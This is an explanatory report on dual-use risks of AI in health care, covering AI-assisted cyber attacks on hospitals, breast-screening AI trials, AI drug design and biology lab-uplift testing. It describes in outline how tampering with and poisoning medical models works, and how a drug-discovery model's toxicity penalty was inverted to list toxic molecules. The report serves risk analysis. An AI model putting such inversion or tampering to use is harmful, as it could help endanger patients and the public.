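# Dual-Use Risks of AI in Health Care: Clinical Benefits, Misuse, Cyber Attack and Patient Data

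## How AI is used in health care and how it can do harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care is software that learns patterns from data and does work that clinicians, researchers or office staff would otherwise do. It analyzes scans, estimates which patients are likely to get worse, writes up consultations and proposes molecules that might become drugs. The same or similar software can also help a criminal break into a hospital's computer systems, reveal information about the patients whose records it was trained on, or propose poisons.

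A tool or ability is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The term predates AI, and export officials have long applied it to goods with both civilian and military buyers, such as certain chemicals and machine tools. In medicine, the people at risk are mostly patients, and the harm usually reaches them through a health system, meaning hospitals, clinics, laboratories, insurers and their suppliers.

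Most American hospitals now use AI of some kind. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% did so in a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Some 69% used predictive AI, which sorts patients into groups or scores their risks, and 77% used generative AI, which produces new text. The share using generative AI inside the electronic health record, the system that holds patients' charts, about doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*) to 61% in 2025. The 2025 survey closed in October, and use is probably higher now.

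Individual doctors have adopted AI just as quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew 1,692 respondents in January and February. Over 80% of physicians reported using AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, described a later survey that also found use rose sharply during the year. Many physicians now use AI when they review the medical literature or make clinical decisions, despite doubts about its accuracy.

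### The kinds of AI at issue

Image classifiers make up most of the medical AI on the American market. A developer trains the program on many thousands of scans with known diagnoses, adjusting it until its scores match them. Given a new mammogram, the finished program can only return a score or mark a suspicious area. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, listed more than 1,300 AI products by December 2025. According to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026), 1,039 of them were for imaging. The classifier runs on the hospital's own computers or the maker's servers and connects to the hospital's scan archive. About 55% of hospitals use AI to help interpret images, and Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of those use only tools from companies other than their record system's supplier.

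Risk predictors do similar work with patient charts. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting readmission and detecting disease early as typical uses. Because predictors need structured data such as laboratory values, diagnoses and vital signs, they are often built into the record system. In 2025, 70% of hospitals used one to predict how inpatients would fare.

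Molecule generators learn from databases of chemical structures and their measured effects, then propose new structures. Scoring programs estimate whether each candidate will hit its target and whether it will be toxic. Drug companies and university laboratories run these tools on research computers, away from patient care. This stage requires chemistry data but no patient records.

A language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, which gives it a general ability to summarise, draft and answer questions. Hospitals use language models most often for ambient documentation, in which software records a consultation and turns the recording into a clinical note. About 73% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than used AI for any other purpose, and 32% had a chatbot that answers patients. The model usually runs on a supplier's servers, so the conversation or chart has to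 travel there and back. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from a third party, and 61% got some from the supplier of their patient record system.

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools and acting on other systems. An agent that books appointments has to read and edit calendars, and one that handles insurance approvals has to open the patient's chart. An agent can reach any data its accounts and permissions allow, so it is hard to say where it runs. Firm figures on the use of agents in hospitals are scarce. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey in which 88% of health organisations were preparing for autonomous agents and 72% already had AI in use that nobody had approved. Imprivata sells software that controls who may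 log in to hospital systems and has an interest in alarming numbers, so the survey is better evidence that use is growing than of how common it is.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers did not build them for medicine, but the models can write both discharge summaries and computer code. That breadth is a large part of why they matter to the rest of this section.

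### Four routes to harm

Attackers can use a general-purpose AI model against a hospital that uses no AI itself. The American Hospital Association (2025), the main trade body of US hospitals, described criminals using AI to scan networks for weak points, write malicious software faster and compose fluent phishing emails in languages they do not speak. It also described callers who imitate an executive's voice and ask the help desk for a new password. AI makes these existing types of crime faster and lets less skilled people commit them. The targeted hospital has no say over the model, and only the model's developer can refuse the attacker's request or close the account.

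Attackers can also tamper with a medical model. The review *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three places where this can happen: the data coming in from scanners and sensors, the knowledge stored in the system, and the results on their way to the doctor. A manipulated result is dangerous because it looks like an ordinary one, so a clinician may base treatment on it. Data poisoning, which means planting false or manipulated examples in the data a model learns from, corrupts the model before the hospital buys it. The American Hospital Association (2026) listed data poisoning among the risks it anticipates but cited no case. So far, the evidence for tampering comes mostly from researchers' experiments, whereas ordinary hacking by criminals is well documented.

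The third route is exposure, in which a model or the chain of systems that feeds it leaks patient information, even if nobody misuses the AI's abilities. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025), the National Academy of Medicine warned that generative systems need vast amounts of sensitive patient data, and urged health systems to learn where those data flow. It attributed the danger to models that take in their own output to refine later answers, which only some systems do. A language model in everyday use does not usually learn from each conversation, so the likelier sources of leaks are stored recordings and logs, a supplier's servers, and a model that memorised records during training. These need different remedies, because a hospital can encrypt and delete a recording but cannot easily remove one patient's data from a finished model.

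Finally, a research model can be used for harm. A program that predicts toxicity so that chemists can avoid it can also be used to search for toxic compounds. Anyone with the model and enough knowledge of chemistry could do this without breaking into a system or exposing patient data. The researchers who decide what to publish are best placed to prevent such misuse.

### Why attackers choose health systems

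Health care reported more ransomware attacks and data breaches to the FBI in 2025 than any other sector, with 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches, according to FBI figures relayed by the American Hospital Association (2026). Ransomware is software that locks files until the victim pays a ransom. Financial services came next, with 447 incidents of both types combined. The FBI relies on reports from victims, so the true numbers are higher in every sector. The American Hospital Association also counted more than 3,200 hacking incidents since 2020, affecting 574 million individuals. That is well above the population of the United States, so many people must have been affected more than once.

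Criminal gangs attack hospitals mainly for money. A hospital that cannot open its charts has to postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere, so within hours it is under pressure to pay. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's adviser on cybersecurity, said that the gangs, mostly Russian-speaking, choose health care because they know disrupted care makes a large payment more likely. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that neighbouring hospitals have to take the diverted patients, who then wait longer.

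Stolen health records also keep their value. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) called much of this information "immutable" in a 2025 proposed regulation, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. A patient can get a new bank account number in a day but can't get a new date of birth or medical history. A thief can therefore exploit a health record for as long as the patient lives, and HHS concluded that the record is probably worth far more than a credit card number.

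Criminals exploit hospitals' dependence on many outside companies. The American Hospital Association reported that over 80% of the stolen records in recent attacks came from suppliers, insurers and other bodies that are not hospitals. It calls the criminals' method "hub-and-spoke" because they break into one supplier, the hub, to reach all of its customers, the spokes. AI tools add more hubs, since each outside developer may hold patient data or have a connection to the hospital's network. Richwine and colleagues found that 88% of hospitals that use AI have at least one tool from a third-party developer.

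Old equipment is the most commonly cited reason that hospitals are vulnerable to cyber attack, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, wrote for the FDA about "legacy" devices, which cannot reasonably be protected against current threats. A scanner or infusion pump may work well for years after its maker stops issuing security fixes, so a hospital has little reason to scrap it. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain*, a trade-press account of an industry survey, reported that many devices were still running past the end of support or with known flaws. But when the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the issue in 2023, HHS told it that the available data did not show device flaws to be a common way into hospitals. Attackers seem to have easier ways in, such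 as a stolen password or a supplier's connection. Old devices are still a concern, mainly because replacing them is slow and AI that finds flaws easily could make them worth attacking.

Health care organisations have little to spend on defending themselves against these threats. Health-ISAC is the body through which they share warnings about threats. A specialist quoted in its *Cybercriminals Flock to Healthcare Businesses as Attacks Surge* called resources hospitals' "No. 1 challenge", above all the budget to hire and keep experienced security staff.

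### Three questions to ask of each case

The first question is whether an AI system's benefit requires the same ability as the harm. A mammogram classifier, the kind of program that helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers in a large trial, takes in an image and outputs a score. It cannot write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), however good it becomes at reading mammograms. Someone might still tamper with its images or extract facts about the women whose scans were used to train it, but a hospital can guard against both without making the classifier worse at finding cancer.

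To fix a flaw in code, an AI model has to find it and understand what an intruder could do with it. The AI developer Anthropic reported that the improvements that made its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview better at patching software also made it better at attacking it. In Anthropic's assessment, the model outdoes all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to attack, and the ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning. The model therefore has no separate harmful part to remove, so a safeguard has to control something else, such as who may use the model or for what.

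The people who benefit from AI in health care are often not the ones who bear its risks. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Yet independent hospitals without any AI face the same AI-assisted criminals, usually with smaller security teams. Similarly, a company may profit from a model built on patients' records, while the patients live with the consequences if those records leak. HHS cited an estimate that victims of medical identity theft spend $13,500 on average to recover from it.

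Safeguards can also get in the way of care or research. Hospitals use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, so a general model that refuses every question about software flaws also refuses the people defending those systems. Privacy protections can make the data used to train a diagnostic model less precise. Even a sensible precaution in an emergency can disrupt care. HHS described an academic health system that was attacked in 2020 and shut down its electronic health record as a precaution, although the malicious software had not reached it. Outpatient imaging was down for 39 days. The attack and the precaution both contributed to that, and it would be hard to say how much each did.

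Some safeguards are less of a burden than they appear, because people will not use a tool they distrust. In the American Medical Association's survey, 86% of physicians said assurances about data privacy were important to whether they would adopt AI in their practice, almost as many as wanted proof that it is safe and works.

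## AI-supported breast screening in Sweden and England

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviewed studies of doctors working with diagnostic AI and found the strongest evidence of benefit in mammography and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer one every few years to women with no symptoms. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each image. According to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a newspaper account based on BBC interviews, under 1% of images in Britain show cancer. Radiologists therefore spend most of this work confirming that healthy women are healthy. Imperial College London put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 29%, or almost 2,000, and cited a forecast of 39% by 2029.

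AI might find cancers that radiologists overlook, and it might take over some of their reading. A Swedish trial tested both at once.

### How the MASAI trial worked

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result of the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national programme to one of two kinds of screening, and later excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

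In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

The trial cut the number of readings by 44%, because about 90% of examinations went to a single reader instead of two. For every 100 women, radiologists did about 110 readings instead of 200, or about 45% fewer. A program that assigned scores at random would save just as much work if it sent 90% of women to one reader. The saving doesn't measure the program's accuracy, so the case for AI depends on the cancer outcomes. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gave the counts behind the published rates.

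| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. MASAI followed women for up to two years to identify these cancers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. In MASAI, it was 338 of 420 women with AI support and 262 of 355 without it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. It was the same in both groups, so AI-supported screening found more cancers without many more false alarms.

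The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Gommers and colleagues saw it across age groups and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers, which have grown into the surrounding tissue, but not for in-situ cancers. In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Hall (2026) highlights that sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it in women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see on an X-ray.

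### Eleven fewer interval cancers

The investigators chose interval cancers in advance as the trial's primary outcome. These are cancers that screening failed to catch, and they tend to be more advanced or aggressive when found. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and many reports of the trial led with this 12% reduction.

That reduction amounts to 82 women against 93, in groups of about 53,000 each. With 175 cases in total, the two groups would typically differ by about 13 even if they received identical care, so chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The p-value of 0.41 means that if AI had no effect on interval cancers, about four trials in ten would still show a gap at least this large in one direction or the other. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gave the difference as 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women, with a confidence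 interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out that the new method is much worse than the old one. The investigators decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit fell just below the 1.20 margin, so AI-supported reading passed. The result is compatible with about 60 to 110 interval cancers in the AI group, against 93 in the control group.

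The trial therefore gives good grounds for thinking that a programme can drop the second reader for nine women in ten without a large rise in missed cancers. It does not establish that interval cancers fall, and as Hall noted, the investigators acknowledged that it was not designed to be large enough to show that. The 20% margin also reflects a value judgement that up to 19 additional interval cancers among 53,000 women are an acceptable risk in return for nearly halving the reading workload. Women and radiologists might not agree on that figure.

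The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous than those in the control group. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), larger (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues offered these comparisons as description only. All three favour the AI group, but the same woman can be counted in each, so they are less independent than they look.

ecancer cited estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. The others were invisible then or had not yet started to grow. By those estimates, even perfect reading would have caught only 19 to 28 of the control group's 93 interval cancers.

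### Why more detection is not yet fewer deaths

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer cancers in the AI group over the following two years. Random assignment should have put roughly the same number of tumours in each group, yet in total doctors diagnosed 65 more women in the AI group.

Some of these 65 women probably had cancers that would otherwise have been found one or two screenings later, so AI led to earlier treatment for them. Others may have had tumours that grew so slowly they would never have caused symptoms. Detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it harms patients by putting them through unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Doctors have no test that can distinguish the two groups.

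Overdiagnosis also inflates a screening method's sensitivity. In the extreme case that all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would mean that AI-supported screening found 273 of 355 cancers, or 76.9%. Its lead over standard screening would shrink from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1, a difference of 11 cancers, the same 11 that chance could explain.

Experts disagree about how worrying the additional cancers are. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel wrote that they suggested a real clinical benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument is reasonable because screening is meant to catch small invasive tumours, but slow tumours are also often small and confined to the breast. Sánchez pointed out that none of the trial's three published analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis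 as an endpoint, and concluded that the effect on both is unknown.

Comparing later screening rounds would help show whether AI merely brought diagnoses forward. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round. MASAI's results cover one round, and any difference in deaths from breast cancer would take many more years to appear.

The trial also took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the investigators collected no data on race or ethnicity. A new version of the same product can behave differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on stored Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer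 version gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the older version would have sent about one in eight of those cancers to a single radiologist, and the newer one about one in fifteen. This update was an improvement, but a hospital can't assume that the trial's results will apply to the next one.

### Evidence outside randomised trials, and the kidney tool RADAR

Other countries have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, cites results from Denmark and Germany. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings while false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither country assigned women at random, so the radiologists, the women or the equipment may have differed between the groups, and a larger sample does not correct for that.

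Randomised or similarly careful comparisons are rare. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work published from 2015 to 2025, found three, including MASAI. In the second, the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. The third, a Korean study in a programme where a single radiologist reads each image, found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without. The reviewers averaged the three results but advised against using the average because the studies had asked different questions.

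Much of the evidence for medical AI is weaker still. In a retrospective study, researchers run a program on old scans from patients whose outcomes are already known or can be looked up. The evidence for RADAR, a kidney-cancer tool reported in December 2026, is retrospective. Such studies are cheap and fast, put no patient at risk, and are a sensible way to decide which tools deserve a trial. But no doctor acted on the program's output, so they can show only what the program would have flagged, not whether a doctor would have believed it or whether the patient would have lived longer.

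Breast screening shows how large the difference can be between flagging cancers on old scans and reducing interval cancers in practice. In the Norwegian records, 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10 from the MASAI version of the software on the earlier mammogram. But in the Swedish trial, where radiologists used that version, interval cancers fell by an estimated 12%, and perhaps not at all. Part of the explanation is that about one woman in ten gets a score of 10 and more than nine in ten of those women have no cancer, so a radiologist still has to decide whom to call back. The same problem would arise in a clinic with a program that finds kidney tumours on old scans. Overdiagnosis would also be a concern there, because some small kidney tumours never cause trouble.

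### EDITH and what it can settle

England is now testing AI in a much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). Cambridge began recruiting in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial started later than the April 2025 date given in BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, which also described five AI products. Four companies are now taking part, and centres in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are due to join.

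ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the entry in a public registry of trials, sets out the design. Each of about 30 centres gets one AI product, chosen at random. The centre then uses three ways of reading, and the day on which a woman attends determines which one she gets:

- Two experts read the mammogram without AI, as now.
- One expert reads it, and AI then looks for cancers the expert missed.
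- AI goes first. One expert reads the images it rates as low risk, and two read those it rates as high risk.

If the readers disagree, a third expert or a panel decides. Images with a very high AI score always go to that stage.

The investigators will count AI as better if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a threshold taken from MASAI. They will accept at most two more recalls (invitations to return for further tests) per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, that means at least 220 more diagnoses and at most 440 more women recalled, most of whom would turn out to be healthy. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, told the BBC that researchers must make sure AI does not lead to unnecessary recalls and that they want to avoid overdiagnosis.

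EDITH should answer several questions that MASAI could not. It compares two ways of using AI, and it will test the competing products on the same set of mammograms. It will also report results by ethnicity and social background, and estimate what each method costs the National Health Service (NHS).

Its primary analysis takes place before the investigators have counted interval cancers, so results on these have to wait for the final analysis, after women have had a second screening or more than three years of follow-up. The wait is worthwhile because British women are screened every three years and Swedish women every 18 months to two years. A cancer missed in Britain has longer to grow, so a method that was safe in Sweden might be less safe in Britain. The investigators also plan to compare how many cancers turn up at the second screening, which will help them assess overdiagnosis.

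EDITH's 660,000 women may not be enough to prove a small fall in interval cancers. At Swedish rates, a trial group would have about 390 interval cancers with standard reading and 340 with AI, a difference that could still just about be due to chance. The longer gap between screens in Britain will produce more interval cancers and so give a clearer answer. The trial's listed outcomes do not include deaths.

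The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned in its response to the launch, *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

Women in EDITH also take on a risk to their privacy. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that CIMAR (UK) Ltd will receive confidential patient information so that AI can read the mammograms in CIMAR's cloud system. CIMAR may hold the information for up to 30 days before deleting it, and none of it will leave the UK. The trial includes women unless they opt out. A woman who has already told the NHS not to share her records for research may still have her mammogram read by AI unless she refuses that separately, although the researchers will not collect her data for the results. An opt-in trial would have respected her choice better,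 but it would probably have recruited fewer women and a less typical group.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Radiologists who read with AI for years may get worse at reading without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez described a study of examinations that doctors did without AI, before and after AI became routine in their work. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

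That is a large drop, about a fifth of the original rate, but the study only compared two periods. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Sánchez called the finding a signal that needs testing and said it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The drop also has to be weighed against the gain while AI is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share found to have an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital whose software always works might accept some loss of unaided skill for that gain.

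Software also makes mistakes, and doctors may follow it when it does. Sánchez reviewed experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Another trial found that wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works. Most of these studies were laboratory exercises, in which readers know that no patient depends on their answers. Even so, they make it less reassuring that a human reads every mammogram. If a radiologist reads less carefully because the program gave a low score, the two readings are no longer independent, and independence is the main reason for having two readers.

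MASAI provides little evidence about whether using AI erodes radiologists' skills. The trial covered less than two years of screening, and its experienced radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, whereas those who train in 2030 may never have worked without it.

EDITH will record readers' performance and experience, which could help show whether using AI worsens their unaided reading. But the same centres do all three kinds of reading, so the same radiologists may read both with and without AI. If using AI does worsen their unaided reading, the control group will get worse care as the trial goes on, and AI will look better than it is. The investigators could look for this effect by checking whether detection in the control group falls over time.

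### When the software is down

In EDITH, if the AI cannot read a mammogram, for instance because the woman has breast implants, two experts read it, as they do now. The investigators will record how often this happens and count these women in the group to which they were assigned, so that the results include the software's failures.

A failure of the whole system is a bigger problem for a programme that has come to depend on it. A centre that screens 1,000 women a week and has cut its radiologists' hours in line with the Swedish result would have time for about 1,120 readings a week. If the software stopped and the centre went back to two readers per woman, it could read the scans of only about 560 women a week. The other 440 would wait, and after two weeks about 880 women would have no result.

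The centre could instead let one radiologist read each image without AI. Nobody would wait, but this is weaker screening than any the Swedish and English trials allow. In the Korean study, single readers found about 12% fewer cancers without AI than with it, which suggests roughly one or two missed cancers among 2,000 women screened over two weeks. Waiting seems better for a short outage, because a delay of some days matters little for a woman without symptoms. After a month or two, that could change.

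EDITH's mammograms go through one company's cloud system, so a fault or an attack there might also stop AI reading at centres across the trial. That matters little now, because the centres still have enough staff for double reading, but it would matter much more in a national programme that had given up the second reader. Altered scans may be harder to notice than an outage, because the software would keep running and could give wrong scores.

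Regular practice without AI would guard against both the loss of skill and the shortage of readers, but it would save less work. If the same centre read without AI on one working day in five, its radiologists would do about 1,300 readings a week, which is 35% fewer than with double reading, instead of 44% fewer.

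## Drug-discovery models and the design of toxic molecules

A drug-discovery model proposes molecules that nobody has made before, whereas a mammogram classifier only analyzes the images it is given. The drug-discovery model's toxicity estimates are therefore useful both to drug companies and to anyone looking for a poison.

### How a model designs a drug

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein in the body and change its activity. Chemists start with a target, a protein that seems to drive a disease, and look for a molecule that fits it. There are far more possible molecules than any laboratory could make, so chemists now do much of the search on computers.

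A generator proposes new structures, and scoring models rate each one, for example on how well the body would absorb it. The software combines these ratings into a single score and lowers it for predicted toxicity. In many systems the score goes back to the generator, which then proposes more structures like those that scored well. After many rounds of this process, known as reinforcement learning, chemists pick a few candidates to make and test.

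*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, gives an early example. Researchers used a generator to design molecules against a protein called DDR1 and made a small number of them, which worked in cell tests. One also behaved well in mice. Critics objected that the model relied on a lot of existing knowledge about what binds to DDR1, and that the much-quoted timeline left out the time spent building the model. A scoring model can also be useful without a generator. Another team trained one to predict which compounds kill bacteria, ran it over large collections of existing molecules and found halicin, a possible antibiotic.

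### The rentosertib trial

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib has the most widely cited patient results of any AI-designed drug. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an aggressive and often fatal disease that scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the company used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK that helps drive scarring, and another to generate a molecule that blocks it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the second system worked from the known shape of part of TNIK and proposed molecules that would bond at one spot on the protein and fill a deep pocket in it.

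The company took about 18 months from choosing the target to naming a molecule for preclinical development, the laboratory and animal studies that come before human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, another review from October 2026, put the usual time at three to five years. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* put the company's own average at 13 months and the industry's at two and a half to four years. The industry figures disagree, and the objection to the DDR1 timeline applies here too, because the company's timeline starts only once the software exists. Even so, the early stage seems much shorter, though the human trials that follow still take years.

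After a first trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Xu, Ren and colleagues tested rentosertib in patients and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* reported that the investigators randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or to rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving which treatment. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines.

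The phase 2a trial was designed mainly to test whether patients could take the drug safely. The investigators also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which tends to shrink as the lungs scar. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by 98.4 mL on average in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL.

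These numbers come from groups of only about 18 patients each. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. If the results in the 60 mg group varied as much, the drug's true advantage over placebo could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 mL. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported that their coughing improved.

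The safety evidence is also limited. The scoping review called the drug safe and tolerable, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. But a group of 18 patients has about a 40% chance of including no cases of a side effect that affects one patient in 20. Xu and colleagues asked for longer trials in more patients from around the world, and the company planned a second phase 2a trial, with 60 patients, in the United States.

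Rentosertib shows that software can produce a molecule good enough to test in patients, and there is some reason to hope that the drug works. In mid-2025 Insilico Medicine itself wrote that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet passed clinical testing. More than a year later, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* still presented rentosertib's 71-patient trial as a standout success, which suggests that no such drug had been approved by then.

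### The 2022 experiment

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to find drugs, tested how their own software could be misused. They had given the question little practical thought until the company had to prepare a conference talk on it.

The company's software normally penalized molecules for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the penalty to a reward, and in under six hours the software produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) stressed that a model built to help find medicines needed only small adjustments to look for poisons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new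 biochemical weapons* (2022) said that a thought experiment had become a computational proof, which should be a "wake-up call" to companies in the field.

In drug discovery, unlike in breast screening, the benefit and the harm depend on the same ability, which is predicting toxicity. A generator without it would be useless for finding poisons, but it would also propose medicines that hurt patients. A developer could build the software so that users cannot reverse the penalty for toxicity, which would help if they were customers working through a website. It would not stop someone who has the program and its code, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did because it had built the model.

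### From a list of molecules to a weapon

The researchers ran the experiment entirely on a computer and made none of the molecules, so each entry on the list was a prediction. Scoring models are most reliable for molecules similar to those they learned from, and a search for extremes moves away from those molecules. Some of the 40,000 would probably be much less toxic than predicted, and others might be unstable or impossible to make.

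Drug discovery shows how much work remains after software lists candidate molecules. Insilico Medicine had a promising molecule on paper, but its chemists still had to make it, test it in animals and produce enough for hundreds of doses. Someone who wanted a chemical weapon would also have to do work that the software did not: obtain materials, equipment and skilled people, avoid being poisoned while making the weapon, and deliver it to its victims.

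von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable and remarked that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. His remark points to a real weakness in the alarm. If the hard part of building a chemical weapon is making and delivering it, a longer list of possible agents helps very little.

The comparison with drugs may overstate the difficulty of the remaining steps. Most candidate medicines fail because they don't cure the patient or because they harm the liver, the heart or something else, whereas a poison doesn't have to be safe or effective as a treatment. New molecules could also make it harder for authorities to stop chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, covers any toxic chemical meant as a weapon, but in practice much of the checking relies on lists of known substances.

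On balance, the experiment is better evidence that a research tool can easily be repurposed than that there is a new route to mass poisoning. The list of molecules was the easiest part of making a weapon. AI would make chemical or biological weapons much more likely if it also helped with the practical work. General-purpose language models might do that, since they can answer questions about a procedure and suggest what went wrong.

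### What novices managed in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models give beginners practical help in the laboratory. The study was in biology, so it applies to chemical weapons only by analogy. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

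The investigators randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, were off, so the trial tested what the models could do without this safeguard.

| | With AI | Internet only |
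|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the core tasks was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759), and the better result for growing cells just missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.059). Participants with AI got further along at 21 of the 22 steps the investigators tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the investigators estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

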